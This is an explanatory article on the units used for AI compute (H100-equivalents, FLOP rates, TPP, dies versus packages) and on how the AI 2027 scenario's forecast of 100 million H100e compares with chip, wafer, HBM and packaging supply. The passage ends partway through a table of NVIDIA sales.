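# H100-equivalents, FLOP and chip counts: the units behind AI compute scenarios and what each implies for chip supply

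## What a compute figure in a scenario measures

AI compute is the hardware that trains and runs AI systems. Forecasts of AI progress often state how much of it will exist by a given date, measured in chips, arithmetic operations per second, gigawatts of electrical power, or H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is computing capacity equal to the rated speed of one H100, a processor that the chip designer NVIDIA announced in 2022, with other chips converted under some stated rule. AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, uses this unit. Its hardware supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that the world will have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.

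The number of chips needed to reach 100 million H100e depends on the type of chip. It would take 100 million H100s, or 40 million of NVIDIA's later B200s, which Dean rates at 2.5 times the H100's speed. It would take about 17 million R200s, which Dean projected at 6 times the H100's speed. Slower chips raise the number. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100e, so the same total would take about 150 million of them. A mixture of these chips could also reach the total.

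Real shipments are just as loose. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks computing hardware), the supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, worth about 2 million H100e. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in a quarter while their computing capacity had doubled. The world total at the end of 2025 leaned the other way. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put it at over 15 million H100e, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) put shipments at roughly 20 million chips, so the average chip was apparently weaker than an H100. (The two counts come from different editions of the same database, so the ratio is rough.)

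### From wafer to server

Even a count of chips leaves open how much silicon, memory and packaging each one contains. That depends on how a chip comes together.

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic of AI. It starts as part of a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, forms the circuits of many identical processors on each wafer, using processes such as N5 and N3. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting up the wafer then takes one to four weeks. Each piece cut from the wafer is called a die, and a die that does the arithmetic is called a logic die.

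Some dies fail the tests. Dean estimates that a wafer yields about 28 working dies of the H100's size. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's gives about 87. Some silicon is wasted because rectangular dies don't fit the wafer's round edge, but 28 still implies heavy losses or a cautious estimate. A die can also work in part. The full design behind the H100 has 144 processing blocks (NVIDIA, 2022), but the faster version of the product has 132 active and the slower one 114, which presumably lets NVIDIA sell dies with a few faults.

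The logic die holds very little memory; the H100's has 50 megabytes of shared cache. The model the chip is running sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the logic die. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM and ship it to TSMC.

TSMC joins the logic dies and HBM stacks with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. CoWoS, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. The HBM has to be on hand before the work can start, and a failed attempt can ruin both a good die and good memory.

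CoWoS capacity is measured in packaging wafers per month, and industry reports put TSMC's capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Packaging wafers are separate from the logic wafers of the first step, so "wafers" alone is ambiguous.

The finished accelerator is a package, and "chip" normally means this object. A package may hold more than one logic die. Packages in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, hold two, and this has already caused confusion. When NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced shipments of 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" (the usual name for NVIDIA's accelerators), he was counting dies. You et al. count 3 million packages.

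Packages then go into servers. An H100 server typically holds four or eight, and a popular Blackwell system holds 72 in one rack. Servers also need ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling, none of which is counted in an H100e figure.

### The H100's own specification

The H100 comes in two main versions, and the faster one, the SXM, is the usual reference. The die and memory-stack figures below come from NVIDIA's 2022 description of the chip, and the rest come from the later datasheet.

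| Property | H100 SXM |
|---|---|
| Logic die | one, 814 mm², 80 billion transistors, TSMC 4N process |
| Memory | 80 GB of HBM3 in five stacks |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes per second |
| Power | up to 700 watts |
| Peak dense rate, 16-bit | about 990 trillion operations per second |
| Peak dense rate, 8-bit | about 1,979 trillion operations per second |

The last two rows differ in precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. The H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. NVIDIA's datasheet lists figures twice as high as those in the table, 1,979 and 3,958, with a footnote that they apply "with sparsity", meaning to matrices with a fixed pattern of zeros that the hardware can skip. The dense rates in the table leave out that doubling. Across all the rates NVIDIA publishes, the H100's peak speed ranges from 34 trillion operations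 per second (64-bit) to 3,958 trillion (8-bit, sparse), a factor of more than a hundred.

The slower PCIe version has the same 80 GB of memory as the SXM but only about three-quarters of its peak speed. It has 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth and a power limit of 300 to 350 watts. A hundred million PCIe H100s would therefore fall well short of 100 million H100e on the SXM standard. The power limit covers only the package. Dean allows about 1,000 watts per H100 for the data centre around it.

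### Work done and speed of work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP counts work done, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can do it. An H100 that ran for one day at its full dense 16-bit rate would perform

990 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 86,400 s ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

and two H100s would get there in half a day.

Forecasts of AI training usually give the total computation, in FLOP. Dean's estimate for one large training run in 2024 is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which corresponds to 100,000 H100s running for four months. At peak speed, those chips would do about 1.04 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time, so the estimate implies a utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) of about 29%. At the same utilisation, 50,000 H100s could do the same work in eight months. Converting a FLOP total into a number of chips therefore requires both a duration and a utilisation.

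The notation makes it easy to confuse a rate of computation with a total. "TFLOPS" on a datasheet means trillions of FLOP per second, while "FLOPs" in a paper on training is often just the plural of FLOP. Dean at one point gives the H100's raw performance as 10¹⁵ FLOP, but the figure is a rate and should read 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

### Stock and yearly output

A factory that makes 10 chips in its first year and 20 in its second has a yearly output of 20 in the second year, and the installed stock at the end of it is 30, less any chips that have failed or gone out of use. AI 2027's 100 million is a stock. Dean's projection has both quantities, in millions of H100e:

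| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output during the year | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Of the 100 million H100e in 2027, factories would have to make 60 million that year, and the other 40 million would already exist. Dean starts from 2 million H100e available before 2023 and assumes that chips remain usable for roughly four years, so the stock in 2024, 2025 and 2026 is slightly below the running total. The 2027 figure includes no retirements, since 40 million plus 60 million is exactly 100 million, but this is probably due to rounding.

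Other counts define the stock differently. Epoch's count (You et al.) adds up shipments without subtracting retirements, and it includes a chip when its maker sells it, which may be some time before anyone switches it on. Epoch's 15 million for the end of 2025 and Dean's 18 million are reasonably close, but they measure slightly different things.

The two quantities also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. In Dean's table, the stock grows 2.5-fold in the last year and output 2.4-fold. The rates are close, but they apply to different bases. "Compute grew 2.5 times" might mean that 60 million new H100e were added to a stock of 40 million, or that annual production rose from 24 million to 60 million.

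### What a scenario audit does

A scenario audit checks whether a scenario's quantities are consistent with each other and with physical supply. The auditor converts each compute figure into units a supplier could count (packages, then logic wafers, packaging wafers and gigabytes of HBM) and compares the result with what suppliers can make in the time available.

Dean estimates that TSMC produced about 2.5 million wafers on its N5 and N3 processes in 2023. At 28 working dies per wafer, that was enough for 70 million H100-sized dies, and AI accelerators used the equivalent of about 2 million, or 3%. The wafer count looks a little high, since Epoch's estimates, derived from TSMC's revenue, total only about 2.2 million for 2024. A correction of that size would still leave AI with a small share in 2023.

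Dean projects that the AI chips made in 2027, which total 60 million H100e, will contain only as much silicon as 25 million H100-sized dies, because later chips do more work per unit of area. At 28 dies per wafer, that is about 0.9 million wafers. Counting each H100e as an H100 die would raise the figure to 2.1 million, and also mistaking the stock for a year's output would raise it to 3.6 million. Epoch's estimates for TSMC's entire output on these processes in 2025 come to about 3.4 million wafers. The scenario therefore needs about a quarter of that output, but the two errors together would make it appear to need more than all of it.

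Inputs other than wafers can also run short. The H200, an update of the H100, differs mainly in having 141 GB of HBM instead of 80. A million of either chip is about a million H100e, but the H200s need 61 million more gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives this kind of difference as the reason for tracking components, since a chip count does not show which part of the supply chain is limiting production.

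The component that limits AI chip production changes over time. Epoch AI found that CoWoS packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by HBM. Across 2024 and 2025, the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers. An audit of 2025 that looked only at logic wafers would therefore have found plenty of room to make more AI chips, even though four companies were buying nearly all the HBM by the second half of the year.

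Epoch assumes that a chip's logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that its packaging capacity and HBM are used about eight weeks before the sale. A chip sold by 31 December 2027 therefore needs a finished wafer by around the third week of October, or earlier if the scenario counts only chips that are installed and running.

The conversions rest on estimates. Manufacturers generally do not publish how many dies survive testing or how many packages fit on a packaging wafer. Epoch AI infers these numbers from public specifications and analysts' reports, then runs thousands of simulations over the plausible values. In about 5% of the simulations for 2025, the four designers use more HBM than the world produced.

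## How an H100-equivalent is calculated

To express a mixed set of chips in H100e, take the number of packages of each type, multiply it by that type's rated speed, divide by the H100's rated speed, and add up the results:

H100e = sum over chip types of (packages × chip's rated speed ÷ H100's rated speed)

Jensen Huang's sales figures for NVIDIA make a convenient example. As You and colleagues read them, the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell packages through October 2025, not counting China. A Hopper chip has the H100's speed, and a Blackwell in its most common form has about 2.5 times that speed. The total is

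4 million × 1 + 3 million × 2.5 = 11.5 million H100e.

Anyone who took Huang's 6 million Blackwell dies for packages would get 19 million.

The formula can also give the H100e value of a single chip when the chip count and H100e total are known. For early 2022, You et al. list 147,645 A100s, NVIDIA's top chip before the H100, and convert them to 46,554 H100e, so each A100 counts as 0.315 of an H100.

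The difficulty is in the words "rated speed", because the published conversions don't all use the same precision.

### Counting 8-bit operations

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments going back to 2022, compares chips by their peak dense rate for 8-bit operations. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these per second as the H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes the major AI labs now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models.

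The 8-bit operations may be on floating-point numbers (FP8) or integers (INT8). The A100 has a fast INT8 mode but no FP8 mode, so it counts as 0.32 H100e. If only floating-point operations counted, its 16-bit rate would be used instead, and it would count as 0.16 H100e.

You et al. rate each chip by its highest speed at a precision of 8 bits or more. Some older chips have no 8-bit mode faster than their 16-bit mode, so they enter the database at their 16-bit speed.

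### Total Processing Performance

AI 2027 uses another measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operation rate by the number of bits in each operation. It comes from US export controls. The current definition dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a Commerce Department rule that rewrote the control-list entry for advanced chips, 3A090, partly to make the calculation simpler. The technical notes to that entry define the measure as

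TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore normally the datasheet's rate in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The notes specify dense rates, and if a chip's TPP differs by precision, the highest value counts.

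For the H100, the precision makes no difference: 990 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800.

A TPP figure may also cover more than one chip. Exporters applying for a licence have to add up the TPP of every integrated circuit in the item they want to ship, according to a copy of the rules that CustomsMobile, which republishes trade regulations, checked in August 2026. A server with eight H100s therefore has a TPP of about 127,000.

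Dean divides a chip's TPP by 15,800 to get its value in H100e, but only counts chips that clear a floor. The chip needs a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4, where performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The H100's is 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and a die of 826 mm², which gives about 6, and Dean set the floor just below that chip. (The floor is not a legal threshold. The 2023 rule's main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, with a lower one of 1,600 for chips whose performance density is at least 5.92.)

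The floor excludes some chips that sold in large numbers. The H20, which NVIDIA slowed down to comply with the export rules and sold in China, has a TPP of 2,368. The 8-bit rule values it at 0.15 H100e, but AI 2027's definition leaves it out. You et al. cite analysts who put 2024 shipments at about a million H20s. Under the 8-bit rule, that is about 150,000 H100e, or 3% of the 5 million that Dean estimates the world produced that year.

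Google's TPU v5e also falls short, with a TPP of about 3,150. Dean attributes about 40% of the 2023 market to companies other than NVIDIA, mainly Google, and You et al. think the v5e was Google's main product by late 2023, so the floor might exclude many of the chips Dean counts. Perhaps it was never meant to apply to individual chips.

Package counts aren't available for a forecast, so Dean calculates from silicon area. The 60 million H100e projected for 2027 comes from silicon with the total area of 25 million H100 dies and an average performance density 2.4 times the H100's. The result is in the same unit as a figure calculated from package counts, but it doesn't depend on an assumption about how many packages factories will make.

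### Dense and sparse ratings

The sparse ratings on NVIDIA's datasheets assume that two in every group of four neighbouring values are zero. The chip can then skip half the multiplications, which is why these ratings are normally double the dense ones. Ordinary models don't have zeros in this pattern, so developers have to prepare a model specially to get this speedup.

The doubling cancels out if both speeds in the formula are sparse, but it distorts the result if only one is. At 8 bits, a Blackwell chip in NVIDIA's GB200 system has a dense rate of 5,000 trillion operations per second and a sparse rate of 10,000. The H100's rates are 1,979 and 3,958. The correct ratio is about 2.5, with two dense rates or two sparse ones. Dividing the sparse Blackwell rate by the dense H100 rate gives 5.1, and dividing the dense Blackwell rate by the sparse H100 rate gives 1.3. Huang's 3 million Blackwells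 should count as about 7.5 million H100e, but these mistakes would give 15 million or 4 million.

Halving a chip's sparse rate usually gives its dense rate, but not always. NVIDIA rates its B300 at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second sparse and 15,000 trillion dense, so halving the sparse rate would understate the dense rate by a third. Amazon advertises a sparse rate for Trainium2 that is four times its dense rate.

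### Rated speeds of the main chips

The table gives the makers' dense ratings, in trillions of operations per second, and each chip's H100e value under both rules. The TPP column uses whichever precision gives the highest result. A dash means the maker lists no separate rate.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | H100e, 8-bit rule | TPP | H100e, TPP rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 0.32 | 5,000 | 0.32 |
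| H100 | 990 | 1,979 | – | 1 | 15,800 | 1 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 0.15 | 2,400 | below floor (0.15) |
| B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.5 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 8.8 | 140,000 | 8.9 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | – | 0.14 | 4,400 | 0.28 |
| TPU v5e | 197 | 394 | – | 0.20 | 3,150 | below floor (0.20) |
| TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | – | 0.93 | 14,700 | 0.93 |
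| TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 2.3 | 36,900 | 2.3 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | – | 0.66 | 10,700 | 0.68 |
| Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 1.3 | 20,100 | 1.3 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 1,600 (assumed) | – | 0.81 | 12,800 | 0.81 |

The B200 and B300 rows are for chips inside NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems. You and colleagues note that these are rated about 10% higher than the same chips sold separately, so a standalone B200 is worth closer to 2.3 H100e. Huawei has published no 8-bit rate for the Ascend 910C, so the table follows You and colleagues in assuming it is about twice the 16-bit rate. The Rubin and Trainium3 ratings date from around the launch of those chips. Makers sometimes revise such figures, so these two rows are worth checking against a current datasheet.

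### Chips whose value depends on the rule

The two rules agree for most chips. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the product of bits and speed stays the same, which is why, according to Epoch AI, the choice of measure rarely matters. It does matter for a few chips, including some important ones.

The TPU v4 is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Under the 8-bit rule, its speed is divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives 0.14 H100e. TPP counts each 16-bit operation as two 8-bit ones, which gives 0.28. The same problem affects its predecessor, the TPU v3, which You et al. record at 123 trillion operations per second, or 0.06 H100e under the 8-bit rule. These chips hardly affect today's total, but giving them a lower value makes growth since 2022 or 2023 look faster.

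NVIDIA claims the B300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the original Blackwell, DataCenterNews reports, but the 8-bit speed is unchanged. Switching production from the B200 to the B300 therefore raised the H100e count of each package by 50% under TPP and left it unchanged under the 8-bit rule. You et al. estimate that NVIDIA shipped 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s through October 2025. Those chips total 6.4 million H100e by the 8-bit rule and 7.6 million by TPP.

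The value for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is even harder to determine. Rubin's 8-bit rate is more than four times its 16-bit rate, so it is worth about 4 H100e at 16 bits and 8.8 at 8 bits. Before NVIDIA published the specification, Dean projected a 16-bit rate of 6,000 trillion operations per second and so a value of 6. That was too high for 16-bit work and too low for TPP. The table lists NVIDIA's 4-bit rate for training models, 35,000, but NVIDIA also advertises a 4-bit rate of 50,000 for running them. If the higher rate counts as dense, which is debatable, Rubin's TPP becomes 200,000 and its value 12.7.

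AI 2027's stock of 100 million H100e would then equal about 25 million Rubin chips at 16 bits, 11 million at 8 bits, or 8 million on the most generous reading of TPP. The number of packages factories would have to make therefore varies threefold depending on which rated speed is used.

Trainium3 shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It is barely faster than Trainium2 at 16 bits but almost twice as fast at 8 bits. A company that replaced each Trainium2 with a Trainium3 would roughly double its H100e under both rules, while its 16-bit capacity would barely change.

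The rated speed of some Chinese chips is in doubt. Epoch AI found three public figures for the Siyuan 590, made by the Beijing company Cambricon: 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a TPP of 4,493. These can't all describe the same chip at its peak. They imply 0.26, 0.35 and 0.28 H100e respectively, and Epoch AI uses 0.26. Huawei's Ascend 910B has variants rated from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

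### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of over 15 million H100e, calculated with the 8-bit rule. The total covers chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The Decoder dates the estimate to 8 January 2026. 15 million H100e is about 3 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second.

A later edition of the methodology, which adds Cambricon, gives a cumulative total of about 20 million H100e, including more than 10 million sold in 2025. Epoch AI does not date the 20 million total. It has also estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, which would make that year's sales two-thirds of the year-end stock. Sales of 10 million would then mean a year-end stock of 15 million, so the 20 million total probably includes some sales from 2026, unless 2025 sales were closer to 13 million.

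Epoch AI thinks that the chip designers it leaves out, such as Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras, account for less than 10% of the world's capacity. Including them would raise a count of 20 million to at most about 22 million. The count also omits gaming chips, some of which people use for AI.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. It attributed the faster growth in 2023, about sixfold a year, to the surge in demand after ChatGPT. NVIDIA had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. Once it does, each Rubin will count as 3.5 B300s under the 8-bit rule, so measured growth could speed up even if growth in the number of packages does not.

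#### How uncertain the estimates are

For most entries, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The A100 entry for early 2022, for instance, has an interval of 113,423 to 191,482 chips, or 35,763 to 60,376 H100e. Each end of the H100e range is 0.315 times the matching chip count, so the interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips NVIDIA sold but not about whether 0.315 is the right value for an A100.

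The January announcement gave no interval for the world total. Applying the factor of 1.5 to the whole 15 million would probably overstate the uncertainty, because an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another. Errors in different years can offset each other in the same way. For Huawei, You et al. estimate 180,000 H100e for 2024 (130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). Adding the low ends and the high ends separately gives a two-year range of 580,000 to 860,000. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 620,000 to 820,000. They are partly shared, because uncertainty about the Ascend's speed affects both years, so the width of the range should fall between these two.

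Epoch AI's confidence also varies by company. It is highest for NVIDIA, because NVIDIA publishes its revenue from AI hardware, and lowest for Amazon. This makes the total more reliable, since NVIDIA's chips make up more than 60% of it by Epoch AI's count. Even so, the model by You and colleagues estimates only 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, while Huang disclosed 3 million, a difference of more than a million H100e.

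An estimate can also be wrong because it assumes the wrong mix of chips. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised their model of Google's production, mainly because experts told them that Google switches to each new TPU faster than they had assumed. The revision raised their estimate of the number of TPUs by about 5% and their estimate of total computing capacity by 36%.

### The case for a single unit, and its limits

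A common unit makes it possible to add TPUs, Trainiums and NVIDIA chips into a single world total. Operations per second would also work, but Epoch AI finds a reference chip more intuitive than a figure like 3 × 10²². It chose the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

The unit is most useful for comparing owners and sites that use different hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which uses NVIDIA chips, had reached 200,000 H100e by February 2025. That June, Amazon's New Carlisle campus set the next record in Epoch AI's ranking of the largest sites, at 300,000 H100e. New Carlisle uses Trainium2 chips and would have needed about 450,000 of them to reach that total. By chip count, it would have looked more than twice the size of Colossus 1, but it had only 1.5 times the rated computing power.

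Using the same unit, Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies the unit to the compute that AI developers use. They rent much of it from those owners, so adding the two sets of figures would count many chips twice.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is based on a chip's specified peak speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It ignores memory, and no real workload runs at the peak rate. Two chips with the same H100e value can therefore perform quite differently in use. The B200 and B300 are equal under the 8-bit rule, yet DataCenterNews reports NVIDIA's claim that the cost of processing very long prompts is up to 1.5 times lower on the newer system. That is a vendor's figure for a favourable case, but Epoch AI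 has found a similar gap across the whole stock of chips. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

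## More chips, larger chips and better chips

Suppose a chip designer's yearly output doubles from 1 million H100e to 2 million. The designer may have shipped twice as many packages, put twice as much silicon into each package, or got twice the speed out of the same silicon. TSMC has to make about twice as much silicon in the first two cases, but no more than before in the third. The H100e total is the same in all three, so an auditor has to work out how much of the growth came from each source before converting it into wafers.

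### Growth as a product

For any batch of chips,

H100e = packages × die area per package × speed per unit of area.

The simplest units are the H100's die area (814 mm²) and its speed per unit of area, so an H100 is 1 × 1 × 1. Dean's figures imply that a B200's two dies together have about twice the H100's area, so a B200 is 1 × 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 H100e. For a mixed batch, the second factor is total area divided by the number of packages, and the third is total H100e divided by total area.

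Total H100e grows by the product of the growth in the three factors. If the number of packages rises 2.5-fold, and area per package and speed per unit of area both double, total H100e rises 2.5 × 2 × 2 = 10-fold, while the amount of silicon rises only 2.5 × 2 = 5-fold.

Because the factors multiply, their percentage increases don't add up to the total. Their logarithms do, so each factor's share of the growth is

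share = ln(growth in the factor) ÷ ln(total growth).

In the example, the number of packages accounts for 0.916 ÷ 2.303 ≈ 40% of the growth, and the other two factors account for 30% each. With no change in area per package, output would have grown fivefold instead of tenfold, so a 30% share doesn't mean that output would have grown 30% less without that factor.

All the speeds have to be at one precision, because in this formula a switch to fewer bits would look like better silicon.

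### Dies and packages

The number of chips and their size both depend on what counts as a chip. Lithography machines can't print a die much larger than the H100's, so NVIDIA added silicon to Blackwell by joining two dies in one package. "GPU" can now mean either the die or the package. Epoch AI interprets Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025 as 3 million packages.

Chips can be counted as packages or as dies, as long as the size and speed factors are also per package or per die. NVIDIA's Blackwell sales up to that point came to about 7.5 million H100e, 1.9 times the 4 million for the whole Hopper generation. Blackwell had 0.75 times as many packages as Hopper, each with twice the silicon area, and the silicon was 1.25 times as fast for its area (0.75 × 2 × 1.25). It had 1.5 times as many dies, each the same size and 1.25 times as fast (1.5 × 1 × 1.25). Multiplying the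 number of dies by the speed of a package wrongly gives 1.5 × 2.5, or 3.75 times Hopper's total.

The number of packages fell by a quarter, so its share of the growth, measured in logarithms, was negative, at −46%. Area contributed 110% and speed per unit of area 36%.

NVIDIA has named its racks by both package count and die count. The main Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, is named for its 72 packages. The corresponding Rubin rack also has 72 packages, with two dies in each, but NVIDIA announced it in March 2025 as the NVL144, after the number of dies. By January 2026, NVIDIA had gone back to counting packages and was calling it the NVL72.

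Anyone who estimates a data centre's capacity from its number of racks therefore needs to know what the number in the rack's name counts. A GB200 NVL72 is worth 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100e. A Rubin rack is worth about 640 by the 8-bit rule, but someone who took "NVL144" to mean 144 packages would get almost 1,300.

### How AI 2027 splits its growth

Dean's forecast starts from silicon area, so it combines the number of packages and the area of each into one factor, total die area. The other factor is performance density.

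| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die area, millions of H100-sized dies | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance density, H100 = 1 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Output, millions of H100e | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |

Between 2024 and 2027, silicon area rises 4.5-fold and output per unit of area rises 2.7-fold, so total output rises 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, area accounts for 61% of that growth and output per unit of area for 39%.

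Dean's headline growth rates are 1.65x a year for production and 1.35x a year for efficiency, which multiply to about 2.2x. The production rate comes from packaging and HBM, which Dean expects to limit chip output before wafers do. Dean expects raw capacity for each to double every year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because manufacturing is getting harder. That gives 1.67x, which Dean rounds to 1.65x. After 2027, Dean expects wafers to become the limit and slow production growth to about 1.25x a year. With efficiency still improving at 1.35x a year, output in H100e would then grow only about 1.7x a year.

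The efficiency rate of 1.35x a year extends a historical trend that Epoch AI measured, and would bring density to 2.2 in 2027. Dean raises this to 2.4, assuming that AI companies will by then have automated some chip design and will be producing many chips specialised for running models. The adjustment accounts for about 5 million of the 60 million H100e, so only a small part of the hardware forecast depends on AI speeding up its own chip supply.

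Dean applies the historical trend of 1.35x a year to performance per unit of area, but it may be a trend in performance per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites similar rates, 1.28x a year for 32-bit speed and 1.38x for 16-bit, as improvements per chip. The distinction made little difference while NVIDIA's top chips all had one die of about 800 mm². Once packages hold two dies, part of the improvement per chip comes from the extra silicon, and multiplying the trend by growth in area would count that part twice.

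#### The missing number of packages

The forecast of 25 million H100-sized dies in 2027 could mean 25 million packages with one such die each, or 12.5 million with two. Dean expects a Rubin package to have 2.4 times the H100's area, so the same total area would make about 10.4 million Rubin packages.

A full three-way split therefore needs an assumption about package size. If the average package in 2024 had the area of one H100 die and the average package in 2027 has the area of a Rubin, the 12-fold growth is

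1.9 (packages) × 2.4 (area per package) × 2.7 (speed per unit of area).

The number of packages would then account for only about a quarter of the growth. Reading the 12-fold figure as 12 times as many chips would overestimate the number of packages by a factor of six. Dividing 12 by Dean's sixfold speed increase for Rubin gives 2, which is about right for packages but much too low for the amount of silicon.

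A density of 2.4 in 2027 also requires the average chip made that year to be nearly as good as a Rubin, which Dean forecast at 2.5. That is a fast changeover, but NVIDIA has managed one before. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell went from 17% of NVIDIA's AI packages in the last quarter of 2024 to 86% in the third quarter of 2025. But the forecast covers all chip designers, so the others would need to keep pace.

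### Rubin and the forecast

Dean's sixfold gain from the H100 to Rubin comes from 2.4 times the area and 2.5 times the speed per unit of area.

The B200 has twice the area of the H100 and is 1.25 times as fast per unit of area. TSMC makes both chips on processes in its N5 family, so most of the overall speed gain comes from extra silicon and the rest from design changes.

The second is from the B200 to Rubin, which Dean expected to be 2.4 times as fast. The forecast attributes 1.2x to area, 1.7x to TSMC's move from N4 to N3, and 1.1x to everything else. (Those three multiply to only 2.24. Either the last factor should be nearer 1.2 or the overall gain over the H100 should be about 5.6.)

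If we accept the sixfold figure, area accounts for 49% of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale, the new process for 30%, and other improvements for 21%. A new process can therefore be the largest source of improvement per unit of silicon area and still contribute less than the added area.

The yearly rate depends on whether the chips are dated by wide use or by first shipment. Dean uses the three years from 2024, when the H100 was in wide use, to 2027, when Rubin should be. A 2.5-fold gain over that period is 1.36x a year, which matches the historical trend. But the H100 began shipping in late 2022 and Rubin in 2026, and over those nearly four years the same gain is only about 1.26x a year.

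The next table compares the forecast with NVIDIA's published ratings. It uses Dean's estimate of Rubin's area throughout because the ratings don't include area.

| Compared with the H100 | Area per package | Speed per unit of area | Speed per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Rubin, Dean's forecast | 2.4 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Rubin, published 16-bit rate | 2.4 (assumed) | 1.7 | 4.0 |
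| Rubin, published 8-bit rate | 2.4 (assumed) | 3.7 | 8.8 |

Dean's forecast was for 16-bit speed, so it should be compared with the third row, where Rubin falls short by a third. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits. If its area is indeed 1.2 times as large, the new process and design together increased speed per unit of area only 1.3-fold, while Dean had expected them to increase it almost 1.9-fold. Rubin's 8-bit speed is well above the forecast, presumably because NVIDIA used the improved process mainly for low-precision arithmetic.

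If Rubin's area turned out to be only twice the H100's, its 16-bit speed per unit of area would be 2.0 times the H100's, still below the forecast of 2.5.

AI 2027's output for 2027 depends heavily on the choice of row. If all 25 million dies' worth of area went into Rubins, it would make 10.4 million packages, equal to 42 million H100e at 16 bits or 92 million at 8 bits. Dean's figure of 60 million lies between the two.

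### Measuring the split in NVIDIA's sales

Epoch AI's sales table, last updated in January 2026, allows the same calculation for real chips. The figures below are for NVIDIA, and the 2025 figures stop near the end of October. Totals may differ slightly because of rounding.

| | Dies per package | Packages, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Packages, 2025 to October | H100e, 2025 to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
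| H100 and H200 | 1 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million | 0.71 million | 0.71 million |
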